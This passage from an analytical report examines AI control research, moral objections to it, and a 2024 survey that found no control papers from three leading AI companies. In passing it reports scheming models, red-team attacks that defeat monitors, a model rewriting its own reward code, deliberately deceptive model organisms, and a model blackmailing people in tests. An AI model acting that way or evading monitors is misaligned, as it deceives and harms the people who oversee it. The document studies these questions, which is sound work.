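Control could also wrong an AI system that has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake. A commenter on *The Case Against AI Control Research* feared that labs would create "a vast surveillance and enslavement apparatus" for misaligned AI systems. Shlegeris sympathised, but replied that the measures he had in mind seemed wrong only to the extent that it is bad to frustrate a system's desire to take over.

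On 80,000 Hours he added that a badly misaligned system would be glad its developers had created it instead of another system, however well they controlled it. This is a weak defence, because a being can prefer its life to never having existed and still have a claim to better treatment.

Greenblatt gave the objection more weight. In the dialogue with Habryka, he called it "decently evil" to use AI systems that really do not want to work for people. He wants labs to ask systems about their preferences and to promise them payment if a future society judges that they did no harm. He recognised that this would be difficult in practice, because a scheming system would probably say that it wanted to work and might not believe that people would keep their promise.

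The objection also applies to many safety methods other than control. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, credits Long, Sebo and Sims (2025) with identifying a structural tension between AI safety and AI welfare. Their list of standard safety methods includes confinement, surveillance and shutdown, but also reinforcement learning (training by reward) and changes to a system's values. *AI Welfare Risks*, a paper accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, argues that both reinforcement learning and restrictions on behaviour could harm AI systems, and describes the conflict with safety as partial. A lab that gave up control for alignment would therefore still face the objection, because it would be changing a system's aims instead of restraining the system. Taken to its conclusion, the argument counts against building such systems at all.

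Some defenders of control argue that losing control of AI systems could be bad for those systems too. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact* reports Carl Shulman's view that an AI takeover could be even worse for their welfare. Robert Long, founder of the AI welfare non-profit Eleos AI, warned in an interview with Rodriguez that people who dismiss AI welfare risk exploiting sentient beings, while people who are too sympathetic might free AI systems in ways that make them harder to control.

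These arguments depend on whether AI systems have interests and, if so, whether control harms those interests more than the alternatives would. Research on what gives rise to feelings or lasting desires could help with the first question. A system's statements about itself are poor evidence, because training shapes them as well as its behaviour. The commenter who spoke of enslavement would tolerate some moral horror to save the world, but doubted that control would save it.

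### Whether work on present misbehaviour carries over to scheming

According to *ControlConf 2026*, most of today's misbehaviour does not come from scheming, so methods developed against that misbehaviour may not work as well on the systems that control researchers worry about most. An agent may break a rule because that is the quickest way to finish a task, and a check can easily catch an agent that makes no effort to avoid it. A company could learn little from the check's success rate on such agents about whether it would catch a system that had studied the check and was waiting for it to fail.

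Changes in how AI systems work could cause a similar problem. Aryan Bhatt argued at the conference that many current techniques would become obsolete or need substantial changes if labs could no longer read models' reasoning, or if models began learning continually while in use. Habryka had raised a version of this worry two years earlier. Greenblatt called the concern serious but still expected control to be roughly possible unless AI capabilities developed in an unlucky order.

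Control researchers can avoid part of the problem by using a red team, since a model instructed to attack the safety measures does not behave like a careless agent. Work on ordinary misbehaviour may also be useful in itself. Alex Mallen of Redwood pointed out that even models focused mostly on their current score could become dangerous if their motives changed as they shared context or memory during deployment.

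The two sides make different assumptions about how much future systems will resemble present ones. Researchers can test these assumptions by trying measures developed against everyday misbehaviour, without changes, against a red team and then against the next generation of models. If the measures usually remain effective, present work is worth more than the conference's warning suggests. Early results give some reason for caution, since one speaker showed that some red-team attacks already defeat strong monitors.

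### When a missing category is a gap

The 2024 survey found no control papers among 80 from three companies, which is a gap only if control research is worth doing. If Redwood is right that control deserves about as much effort as alignment, the shortfall is severe. Shlegeris's figure of 20% would correspond to 16 of the 80 papers, although he was talking about effort across the whole field, not papers from three companies. If Wentworth is right, publishing no control papers was a reasonable choice, and he might worry more about a shortage of research on judging work that people cannot easily check. If Kulveit is right, the absence of control papers could even be a good thing.

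The kind of control research also matters, because if work on present misbehaviour does not carry over to future systems, a company could publish many control papers without addressing the important problem. The opening talk at *ControlConf 2026* raised the possibility that safety depends less on how many techniques are available than on whether labs will give up some capability to use them. If so, a count of papers would not measure the more serious shortage, which is of labs willing to make that trade.

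Of these objections, only Kulveit's and the moral one imply that a lab should do no control research, and the moral one also applies to much alignment research. Wentworth's arguments limit how much investment control deserves, but even he gives successful scheming by early systems a probability that would be alarming in most industries. That justifies some control research, though not the equal investment that Redwood argues for. A complete absence of control research would therefore be a real gap, but the companies may have been doing the work in a form the survey did not count or under another name.

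## How the 2024 survey counted safety papers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published the survey to help governments and philanthropists decide which safety research to fund. Delaney and colleagues reasoned that funders who ignore what companies are likely to study might waste money duplicating that work. They also thought funders might want to back different approaches from the companies, in case some failed. Other funders should therefore perhaps support categories with few company papers.

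The survey covers technical research into "safe AI development", which the authors define as developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. This is broader than alignment, because it includes making a well-behaved model harder for people to misuse. The authors left out three other kinds of technical research that can reduce the same risks:

- reducing the risks from AI systems that are already in use
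- supporting AI governance, for example by making dangerous models harder to steal
- strengthening the settings in which AI systems operate, for example by using AI to defend against cyberattacks.

The first exclusion nearly covers control, because control mostly concerns models in use, even if only inside the company that built them. The survey still gave control its own category.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) reused part of the survey's list of papers and described the survey as covering only pre-deployment technical research. They also counted research on deployed systems and on policy, because companies now sell language models for many purposes.

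### Choosing the categories

Delaney and colleagues started with seven research agendas and overviews of the field, published between 2016 and 2024, some about alignment and others about the safety of machine learning in general. They also consulted several experts and grouped the approaches they found into eleven categories. At least five of the seven sources are older than the term "AI control", so the control category probably came more from newer work or from the experts.

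The survey's categories did not come from the companies' papers, so a category could turn out to be empty. If the categories had come from grouping those papers, control would not have appeared in the results at all.

### Finding and sorting the papers

A paper had to meet three conditions:

- It appeared on the website of Anthropic, (Google) DeepMind or OpenAI, or its first author listed one of them as an affiliation.
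- It came out between January 2022 and July 2024.
- It was relevant to safe AI development. The authors judged this from the title and abstract, and read further if they were unsure.

The brackets around "Google" reflect a merger. The survey counts only DeepMind until April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, and counts the combined Google DeepMind after that. The authors chose these three companies as arguably the leading developers of advanced AI. They left out Meta, Microsoft and the rest of Google.

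The researchers searched the companies' websites and arXiv. On the websites, they went through the posts by hand and looked for links to papers. On arXiv, they used code to collect papers from the period the survey covered that had certain safety-related terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. They then checked the results by hand.

Searching the websites helped because a research database can omit a company's papers entirely. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, a large open research database, so they added papers from the companies' own sites, including some that the survey had already collected.

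The first-author condition is simple to apply, but it gives a company either full credit for a paper or none. If only the last two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the paper fails the affiliation test and enters the survey only if it appears on a company's website. Strauss and colleagues would credit OpenAI with half a paper. Their method captures more joint work, while the survey's method excludes papers to which a company's staff contributed only a little.

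The two searches produced 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to the category that fit best, even if it was relevant to several. They checked their choices with a language model and changed some as a result, but made the final decisions themselves. They chose human feedback, for example, over the language model's suggestion of interpretability for an OpenAI paper on training models to write answers that are easier to check.

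The survey assigned each paper to one category, so the totals add up to 80, but the results don't show when a paper is also relevant to a second category. The survey mentions one overlap in its section on power-seeking. In one experiment, a model tried to rewrite the code that determined its own reward. The survey cites this as evidence about power-seeking, but notes that it also belongs to research on model organisms, models that researchers deliberately build to have a dangerous trait.

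### What the 80 papers were about

The corrected results were as follows, with percentages rounded:

| Category | Papers | Share | Aim of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Make better use of human judgements in training, including on work that people struggle to judge |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people can understand |
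| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Keep a model reliable on unusual inputs, including ones designed to trick it |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Test whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Find out whether AI systems try to gain power or resources, and discourage it |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Make a model's statements match the information and reasoning it relies on |
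| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Find new ways of building AI that make it safe from the start, for example with mathematical proofs |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to design a bioweapon |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Build simple models with a dangerous trait in order to study it |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Reduce risks that arise when AI systems interact |
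| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Make models less dangerous even if they are misaligned |

The four largest categories contain 69 of the 80 papers. The largest, human feedback, includes the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. It also includes scalable oversight, such as having one AI system judge another against written principles, or having two systems criticise each other's arguments in front of a human judge. Most of this work is alignment research, because the judgements are used in training.

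Some of the smaller categories, such as unlearning, come closer to control. Researchers mainly use unlearning to prevent misuse, and in one experiment it reduced a model's score on questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity almost to the level of guessing. But Delaney and colleagues point out that it might also remove what a model knows about its own training and oversight. That use would count as control, because a power-seeking model would find it harder to plan against its supervisors.

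The authors applied the relevance condition fairly strictly. Companies had also published work on making models forget personal data, which can help the companies comply with European privacy law. The authors called this work valuable but did not count it, because it has less to do with large-scale risks.

Model organisms are named after the mice and other animals that biologists study in place of humans. In the survey's example, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to be deceptive and found that they generally stayed deceptive after standard safety training. Control researchers can also use such models, because they need safety measures that work even when a model misbehaves.

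The differences among the smaller categories mean little, because each paper makes up 1.25% of the total and the bottom seven categories together contain only 11 papers. Classifying one paper differently could have given control as many papers as model organisms. The contrast between control and the largest categories is much more secure, since reclassifying a few papers would not bring control near 19 papers, let alone 31.

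### The first version and its correction

The institute published the survey on 12 September 2024, according to Delaney and colleagues. That version covered 61 papers. The authors then discovered that errors in their code had excluded some relevant arXiv papers. They apologised and described the errors on the code-sharing site GitHub. On 25 September they finished a corrected version with 80 papers, nearly a quarter of which the first version had missed.

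Delaney and colleagues counted no control papers in the corrected survey, and almost certainly none in the first version. The first version had papers in eight categories and none in the other three. After they added the missing papers, only multi-agent safety and control were empty. The category that gained its first paper was probably model organisms, which had only one in the corrected version. Control could have had a paper in the first version only if they had since removed or recategorized it, and their account of the correction doesn't suggest that they did.

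The corrected text seems to retain an old figure. In discussing why companies study interpretability, Delaney and colleagues write that Anthropic produced "12 out of the 17 papers" on the subject, but their full results give 19. Anthropic could therefore have produced 12 to 14 of the 19, depending on who wrote the other two. The discrepancy does not affect the count of control papers, but 19 is the total to quote for interpretability.

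### Research that the count leaves out

Delaney and colleagues' method misses unpublished research and research that companies share in some form other than a paper, which they call a potentially significant limitation. How much it misses probably varies by category. They consider interpretability relatively safe to publish, but some research on defending models against attack could help attackers. They therefore suspect that companies do more work on robustness than the count of ten papers reflects. To allow for missed work, they also examined what companies stand to gain from each kind of research.

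Companies partly determined which of their publications counted as papers. The survey included Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates* because the company's website listed the series as a paper. Similar notes on a discussion forum would not have counted unless a company presented them the same way. This meant the researchers did not have to decide how polished a paper must be, but a company that called more of its publications papers could get a higher count for the same amount of work.

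The survey also counted no papers on multi-agent safety, but Delaney and colleagues say this zero understates what companies were doing. DeepMind had developed Melting Pot, a set of tests of how AI systems cooperate and compete in groups, and had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems. The survey's rules excluded its relevant papers for various reasons. Some had a first author from another organisation, some had no link on DeepMind's website, and some had titles, such as "Melting Pot 2.0", that contained none of the search terms. Delaney and colleagues also noted, as a sign of considerable interest in the subject, that senior figures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on the board of a non-profit that supports such research.

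A paper count also gives a minor result the same weight as a major one. *List of AI safety papers from companies 2023 2024*, a later collection based partly on the survey's spreadsheet, warns that some papers are much more valuable than others.

### Amount of research and promise

Delaney and colleagues did not rank the categories by how promising they were, and they say that nobody should use the survey alone to choose what to fund. A funder would also need to know whether an approach is likely to work, whether it has other benefits or could do harm, and which institutions are best placed to pursue it. The count of zero control papers therefore does not show whether control research is a good investment.

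A later survey from the same institute, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), did attempt a ranking. It asked researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research from 1 to 5 for importance and tractability. Importance meant how far solving the area's main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. Tractability meant how much progress an extra $10 million could bring within two years. Each area's promise score was the product of its two average ratings, with a maximum of 25.

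The area closest to control among the five highest-ranked was the oversight and monitoring of AI agents based on language models. It came fourth:

4.67 × 4.22 = 19.7

O'Brien and colleagues caution that the results are only directional. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 took part, and most rated only a few areas. Nine people rated the monitoring of agents, more than any other area in the top five, while the first-place area had only three ratings for importance. The result is modest evidence that experts see promise in one part of control, but it doesn't show how much attention the rest deserves, because oversight and monitoring can also catch ordinary mistakes and misuse by people.

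## Why the survey found no control papers

Hardly anyone had published a paper on control by July 2024, when the survey period ended. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one that explicitly studied it, and it came from Redwood Research, a non-profit, so it could not count towards the total for Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Unless those companies had published control papers that nobody in the field had noticed, their total had to be zero. The lack of control papers in the field explains more of the result than any of the survey's rules.

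Redwood Research had published one or two explicit control papers before August 2024, depending on how strictly one applies the term. *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, which Redwood dates to December 2023, has Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt as first author. Redwood's *Reading List* covers almost everything the organisation has written about AI risk, and its section on controlling misaligned systems includes only one other paper from before August 2024. Greenblatt is also that paper's first author, but its title does not mention control. The next paper in the section dates from November 2024.

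*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* is a better check than Redwood's list of its own writing, because the review's compilers searched arXiv, conferences and forums for work from the whole field. In the entry on control evaluations, they name only people from Redwood and estimate that the equivalent of nine people worked on the subject full time, compared with more than 100 each for interpretability and safety evaluations. They spent only about an hour on each entry and used only public information, so they could easily have missed a small team inside a company, but they were less likely to miss a published paper with "control" in its title.

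Delaney and colleagues also thank Redwood's Buck Shlegeris for feedback on the survey. Few people were better placed to spot a company paper they had missed, although nothing shows that they asked him to look for one.

The survey covered 31 months, and the term "AI control" existed for only the last seven or eight of them. Redwood writes in its *AI Control Reading List* that people had discussed the basic idea for some time but that systematic publication increased significantly from late 2023. A company that took up the idea after reading Redwood's paper would have had until July to design and run experiments and publish the results.

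With so few papers in existence, even a company total of zero would not be surprising. Suppose that the three companies wrote half of all safety papers, and that each control paper was as likely as any other to come from them. If the world had only two control papers, the chance that neither came from the companies would be:

50% × 50% = 25%

The lack of control papers still reflects on the companies, which had access to the most capable models and more staff than Redwood, the small non-profit that started the subject. But the subject was so new that counting papers would have shown little of the work on it, even at Redwood. If Delaney and colleagues had included Redwood as a fourth organisation, they would have found only one or two control papers, although Redwood lists control first among its main focus areas. Redwood's *Reading List* has at least six essays on control from the same months,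 none of which would have counted.

### Control work under another name

Delaney and colleagues note that control resembles earlier work in which AI models help people check the output of other models. They classified such work as human feedback, so the 31 papers in that category would include any company paper that was useful for control but did not use the word.

OpenAI published two papers of this kind in mid-2024. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to point out errors in code written by another model. On code with naturally occurring errors, human judges preferred its comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. It also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, though it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist.

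A lab that suspected its programming model of sabotage would want a reviewer like this, but McAleese and colleagues describe their work as scalable oversight. Their main aim was to improve the human judgements that OpenAI uses in training. They tested the reviewer on ordinary mistakes and on bugs that contractors had planted, but not on code from a model that was trying to cause harm, so their results don't show how well it would work as a control measure.

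Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions that people and weaker models could check more easily. Delaney and colleagues classified this paper under human feedback. It comes closer to control research because the training also used a model that tried to get wrong answers past the check, but Kirchner and colleagues present the method as one that could help align superhuman models. *Shallow review* also listed both OpenAI papers under scalable oversight, so Delaney and colleagues were not alone in classifying such work outside control.

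Some work on safety evaluations also served a control purpose. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) summarise recent research by Google DeepMind's main existential risk team in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. They describe the team's paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* as the broadest set of such tests published so far, and consider the company's tests of Gemini 1.5 sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. Redwood regards tests like these as a special case of control evaluation.

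If the survey's 80 papers include all three of these, moving them to control would give that category just under 4% of the total, more than unlearning or safety by design. Reaching Shlegeris's figure of 20% would take 16 papers, or 13 more. Taking all 16 from human feedback would mean reclassifying more than half of that category, including papers whose only connection with control is that somebody judges a model's answers.

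The number of control papers depends on how loosely control is defined. *Shallow review* has a chapter called "Control the thing", which includes standard training on human feedback, and estimates that more than 1,000 people work on that training. By this definition, the companies would have had dozens of control papers, but most would have been alignment research, which Redwood distinguishes from control.

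The best-fit rule therefore hid research that might be useful for control, but it is unlikely to have hidden an explicit control paper, because Delaney and colleagues had a category for such papers.

### Papers the search could have missed

The authors could have missed a company's control paper in their search if, for example, the company did not link to it and the paper's title contained none of the search terms.

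The survey also found no papers on multi-agent safety, largely because of its search rules. Delaney and colleagues cite five publications to show that DeepMind had worked on the subject despite the zero count. Four of the five date from 2022 or 2023, within the survey period. If all four had counted, multi-agent safety would have had more papers than power-seeking or honest AI.

The survey cites no company work on control that it had to leave out. This is weak evidence that no such work existed, because the authors may not have known of any. But they were willing to point out where their count misrepresented a company, and they did so for the other category with no papers.

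An outsider tested the survey's coverage of a second area, interpretability. When Stein-Perlman (2024) shared the IAPS survey on LessWrong, Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that it had missed about half of the company's interpretability work and that two papers seemed to be in the wrong category. Oscar Delaney explained that a language model had assigned those labels and that the authors had since corrected them, and he asked which papers were missing.

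Conmy listed three:

- McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one layer of a language model, another layer could partly compensate.
- *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) improved a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.
- Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, improved the same kind of tool in a different way.

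None of the three titles contains the word "interpretability". Conmy added two blog posts that he considered comparable to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, which the survey had counted. He also added two papers that would qualify if the survey defined interpretability as loosely as it defined human feedback. He thought the human feedback category included almost any paper on adjusting a trained model that mentioned aligning something.

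Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had not appeared in either search and agreed that this was a limitation. But the authors would not add them, because adding papers that one reader happened to know about would treat the companies inconsistently. This was reasonable for comparing companies, but it left a known undercount in the results.

The survey's figures allow a rough check on Conmy's estimate. Anthropic wrote at least 12 of the 19 interpretability papers, so Google DeepMind wrote at most seven. If the search missed three other DeepMind papers, it missed at least three out of ten. If all seven of Conmy's additions count, it missed at least half. The estimate is plausible, but only if the blog posts and the papers that fit a looser definition of interpretability are included.

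A control paper could have had an equally unhelpful title. *Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats*, a Redwood paper from November 2024, would not turn up in a search for words like "safety", "alignment" or "control". If a company had published a similar paper without linking to it, the survey would have missed it. The first-author rule could also have excluded a paper led by someone at Redwood with help from company staff.

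A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post suggested adding a flowchart like those in scoping reviews, which map the research on a subject. The flowchart would have shown how many papers the authors found and rejected at each stage. Readers could have seen whether the authors had considered any papers close to control and why they had left them out.

The exclusion of research on deployed systems is less likely to have mattered. Delaney and colleagues note that control could also be relevant during training, and they gave it a category, so they would have had little reason to reject a company's control paper as out of scope.

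Shah, Farquhar and Dragan's summary of Google DeepMind's safety work provides a check on the survey's count of zero control papers for the company that doesn't depend on the survey's search. They compiled it from inside the company, and it covers 2023 and the first part of 2024. It lists no control papers, even though it includes two of the papers Conmy found missing, along with blog posts and work with outside researchers. It lists the team's three "big bets" as scalable oversight, interpretability and frontier safety, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities. Control appears only in the future plans, where the team hopes to use "the control framework" to help evaluate measures such as monitoring.

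That summary covers only what the team considered its key work, so it could have left out a minor paper. It also doesn't cover Anthropic or OpenAI. The conclusion that those two published no control papers depends more on the manual search of their websites and on other people's lists, which include no control papers from any of the companies in that period.

The survey's cut-off date mattered more than its scope. Redwood Research's first control paper was only seven months old when the survey period ended, and Redwood reports that AI companies have since built on it. One of them, Google DeepMind, published a full plan for control, *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026), two years after the cut-off.

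### How much a zero could hide

Two simple calculations show how many control papers the companies could have had without the survey finding any. Suppose first that the 80 papers are a random draw from all the companies' safety work, and that a share *p* of this work is about control. The chance that none of the 80 is about control is:

(1 − *p*)^80

A zero becomes too unlikely to accept, by the usual 95% standard, when this chance falls below 5%. The largest share that passes is:

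*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) = 3.7%

On these assumptions, up to about one in 27 pieces of company safety work could have been about control. Shlegeris's figure of 20% would be far outside this range, since fewer than one in 50 million samples of this size would then contain no control papers.

But the 80 papers are not a random sample. Delaney and colleagues tried to collect every paper that met their conditions. They were more likely to find papers with an obvious safety term in the title, and they could not include internal projects. The 3.7% figure accounts only for uncertainty from chance, so if companies mostly kept their control work internal, its true share could be well above that.

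The calculation also treats the share as constant over 31 months, although almost nobody used the term "AI control" for the first 23. A fairer comparison would use only the papers from January to July 2024. If the 80 papers were spread evenly over the period, about 18 would fall in those seven months. The upper limit would then be:

1 − 0.05^(1/18) = 15%

This limit of 15% is four times as high as the limit for all 80 papers, so the survey provides much less evidence about the companies' interest in control after Redwood's paper than its total suggests. The result still counts against a share of 20%, which would produce no control papers among 18 less than 2% of the time. The companies probably published more in later months, which would make the limit somewhat lower than 15%.

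The second calculation concerns papers that existed but did not turn up. Suppose that the search had a recall of 50%, meaning that it found half of the relevant papers, as Conmy's estimate suggests for Google DeepMind's interpretability work. Suppose also that it had the same independent chance of missing each control paper. The chances of missing all of them would be:

- One paper: 50%
- Three papers: 50% × 50% × 50% = 12.5%
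- Five papers: 50% multiplied by itself five times, or about 3%

The search could thus easily have missed one control paper. It would have been unlucky to miss three, and very unlucky to miss five.

The weakest assumption here is that the search would miss each paper independently. It missed the three interpretability papers for much the same reason, and it could have missed a company's control papers for a single reason too. They might all have come from one team whose work the company did not link to, or all have used vocabulary that the search terms did not cover. In the extreme case, the search would find either all of the papers or none, so the chance of missing five would be 50%, the same as the chance of missing one.

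The recall of 50% is also uncertain, because it comes from one researcher's knowledge of one subject at one company and includes items that the survey's rules excluded. Recall for control papers could have been higher, because researchers promoting a new agenda have a reason to put its name in their titles, or lower, because the authors had only one paper to learn the vocabulary from.

Both calculations show only how surprising the zero would be if hidden papers existed, not how likely it is that they did. The other lists are better evidence of that because their compilers did not use the same search. Redwood, *Shallow review* and Google DeepMind's own team all had different reasons to include a company paper on control, and none of them lists an explicit one from before August 2024. The survey may have missed a paper or two, but it is unlikely to have missed a substantial body of published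 control research.

### What a count of papers cannot measure

The survey's count of zero therefore suggests only that, by July 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published few, if any, papers described as control research. The companies had published some work that could help with control, mostly as research on human feedback or safety evaluations.

The number of papers is a poor guide to effort. McAleese and colleagues collected data for several months, across many versions of their model, and paid contractors who took around fifty minutes to review each example. Their paper counts the same as one of Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates*. Papers also appear some time after the work begins, so a company that formed a control team in early 2024 could have had several people at work by July and still have published nothing.

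Stein-Perlman was interested in the survey as a first step towards measuring the value of each company's safety publications. He wrote that the best available method was to count the papers and perhaps ask friends for their impressions. He called counting crude because it ignores the papers' quality and sometimes misses valuable work that never becomes a paper.

Stein-Perlman later made a rival list of company safety research from 2023 and 2024, which also includes work in other forms. He had planned to ask safety researchers to score each item so that readers could compare the companies on quality as well as quantity, but he put the plan aside because he expected trouble finding scorers. His list also mostly leaves out collaborations with outside researchers, so it would not show whether company staff had helped with control papers that other organisations led.

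Greenblatt raised a similar objection when another reader took the survey's small total as evidence that most safety research happens outside the leading companies. He said that counting papers was not a good way to settle this, although he thought outside research had probably done more for safety overall. His own paper would count as only one, even though it started a new line of research.

A company can also use control measures, such as limits on what an internal model can access, without publishing research on them, and the survey would not have recorded those measures. Whether the companies did more control work than they published depends partly on what they stood to gain from control research and from publishing it.

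## Whether companies have reason to do and publish control research

Delaney and colleagues allowed for unpublished work by asking what companies would gain from each kind of safety research. When a category has few papers, companies may well be doing some of the work in private if it is valuable to them, but they probably do little of it if they gain little from it. They used the same analysis to predict which categories would grow over the next few years.

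### Three incentives

They considered three incentives:

- Reputation: a company known for safety may find it easier to attract staff and customers, and a serious accident would damage its name.
- Regulation: research may help a company comply with present or future rules, such as a requirement to explain decisions made with AI.
- Usefulness: some safety research also improves the product. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and made chatbots much more helpful.

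Delaney and colleagues left the values of employees and leaders out of their analysis. Reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for the founders of all three companies, but they could not tell which kinds of safety research this would favour, and they thought profit might matter more as the financial stakes grew. The omission is a weakness for a field as small as control, where a few committed employees could produce the first papers without much commercial reason. Delaney and colleagues suspected something similar in interpretability, where Anthropic's large output may reflect the company's history and values.

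The survey found little incentive of any kind for companies to do or publish control research. The research has limited publicity value and would mainly affect a company's standing among experts. The survey also speculated that companies might dislike the publicity, because control measures presuppose that a model could have intentions its developer does not want. It found no existing or planned regulation specific to control. Control would not make a system more useful, except by allowing a company to deploy it when the risk of misalignment would otherwise be too high.

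Some anecdotal evidence supports the worry about publicity. A commenter on the 2025 forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* recalled that Anthropic's reports of Claude blackmailing people in tests led to many news articles vilifying the model. The commenter felt that the press had punished the company for its openness. Although those reports were not control research, a company could expect similar headlines if it announced that its control measures had caught a model misbehaving.

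Another commenter doubted that business customers would reward a supplier for reducing catastrophic risk, since everyone bears that risk whichever supplier they choose. Customers do care about failures that hurt them directly, so a company has more commercial reason to stop an agent from deleting a customer's database than to guard against sabotage of its own safety research. Some measures would serve both purposes. The post's author gave the example of a model diverting computing power to unauthorised tasks, which would cost a business money and might also be a sign of greater danger.

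The finding on regulation is out of date. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) cites guidance from a European code of practice and a California law, so companies probably have more regulatory reason to do safety work in general than they did in 2024.

The exception for usefulness could be worth a lot, depending on what the company would do without control. Suppose a deployment would earn $100 million and control measures would cost $10 million. A company that would otherwise hold the model back gains $90 million by paying for the measures. A company that would deploy the model anyway spends $10 million and gets only a lower risk of accidents.

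Some companies may already be using their models internally without protection. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported a warning by the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". This is indirect evidence, since safeguards include more than control measures. A company in this position cannot gain permission to use its models by adding control, because it already uses them. Its reason to add control would have to be fear of an accident or outside pressure.

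### Why control was not on the list of likely gaps

Delaney and colleagues did not expect companies to gain much more reason to pursue three categories of research that had few or no papers: model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design. They warned that these might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists, academics or civil society. They did not include control in this group, and predicted that companies would be more likely to take it up if outside researchers showed it was promising.

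Their reasoning for these categories, and for unlearning, which they also expected to grow, was roughly as follows:

| Category | Reputation | Regulation | Usefulness | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Small, mostly among experts; possible bad publicity | No specific rules known | Only by allowing wider deployment | Some growth if outsiders show promise |
| Unlearning | Helps avoid embarrassing leaks | Helps with privacy law and safety arguments | Only by allowing wider deployment | Some growth |
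| Model organisms | Small; could cause alarm | Could bring new rules and liability | Small | Likely gap |
| Multi-agent safety | Weak, because blame is hard to assign | Hard to write rules for | Grows as agents spread | Likely gap |
| Safety by design | Little public attention | Hard to require before results appear | Unlikely soon | Likely gap |

In a comment under Stein-Perlman's post, a reader called sanyer asked why control was not on the list, since it had no papers and, by the survey's analysis, companies had few incentives to work on it. The question is fair given the table, since multi-agent safety at least promises better products and unlearning helps companies comply with privacy law.

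Delaney and colleagues found no particular reason why control would be incompatible with companies' incentives, but they found obstacles to work in all three areas they considered likely gaps. Research on model organisms might alarm the public. It could also make a court more likely to find a company negligent, by showing that the company knew how its product could fail. In multi-agent safety, it may be unclear which developer is to blame for a failure. Safety by design could require companies to abandon the methods on which their products depend, whereas they could add control measures to the models they already have.

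Companies' incentive to work on control could also grow on its own. The authors expected more work on power-seeking if models became capable enough to seek power in dangerous ways, because companies would then have an immediate problem. They did not apply this reasoning to control, but it fits control at least as well.

However, some of the obstacles to model organisms apply to control too. A company whose monitoring catches a model attempting sabotage learns that its product could be unsafe, and may face awkward questions from the public. A company that expects to find nothing has less reason to fear these outcomes. Sanyer similarly argued that if model organisms proved hard to produce, this would suggest that alignment was easier and weaken the case for regulation.

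A more serious problem is that the forecast depends on outsiders doing the early work, and at the time almost all of it came from Redwood Research. A funder who left control to companies because it was not on the list could have prevented the demonstration that was supposed to persuade those companies. Sanyer was therefore right that control needed outside support then. The authors may still have been right that companies would follow, and Google DeepMind's later roadmap fits their prediction.

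### Why safety research stays unpublished

A company may do control research and not publish it. *On closed-door AI safety research* expresses confidence that leading labs keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why, and suggests that ordinary reasons such as lack of time probably explain most of it. It also raises the possibility of "safety hoarding", in which decision-makers hold back important findings for commercial gain, for example to be the only safe supplier or to have a head start when regulation tightens.

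The post and the 2024 survey discuss commercial value as one reason not to publish safety research. This reason probably applies less to control than to most safety research, because companies want to hide work that would make a competitor's models more capable, and control does little for capability. Even a strong commercial motive does not always prevent publication. Scalable oversight falls in the survey's largest category of papers, although a commenter on the post argued that labs would not want to publish it by default because it is so useful for building better models.

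Three other reasons seem to apply to control more strongly:

- Writing a paper takes time, and researchers may not consider engineering work novel enough to publish. Much of control consists of adapting established security practices to a company's own systems.
- A company that publishes a safety technique may face criticism if it then decides that the technique costs too much to use. Many control measures add a cost every time a model acts, while most of the cost of alignment training comes before deployment.
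- A company may not want to draw attention to a problem it cannot solve. A red team that defeats every available measure has produced exactly this kind of result.

People who have worked at OpenAI give differing accounts of how much of its safety research is published. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it was unpublished, but he was describing work focused on practical risks such as hate speech and self-harm. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that most of its research relevant to existential risk did get published, though he later added that he might be unusually good at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, had met resistance to publishing work that drew attention to existential risks. Control is closer to the research Gao and Adler had in mind, so French-Owen's remark is weak evidence that OpenAI has much unpublished control research.

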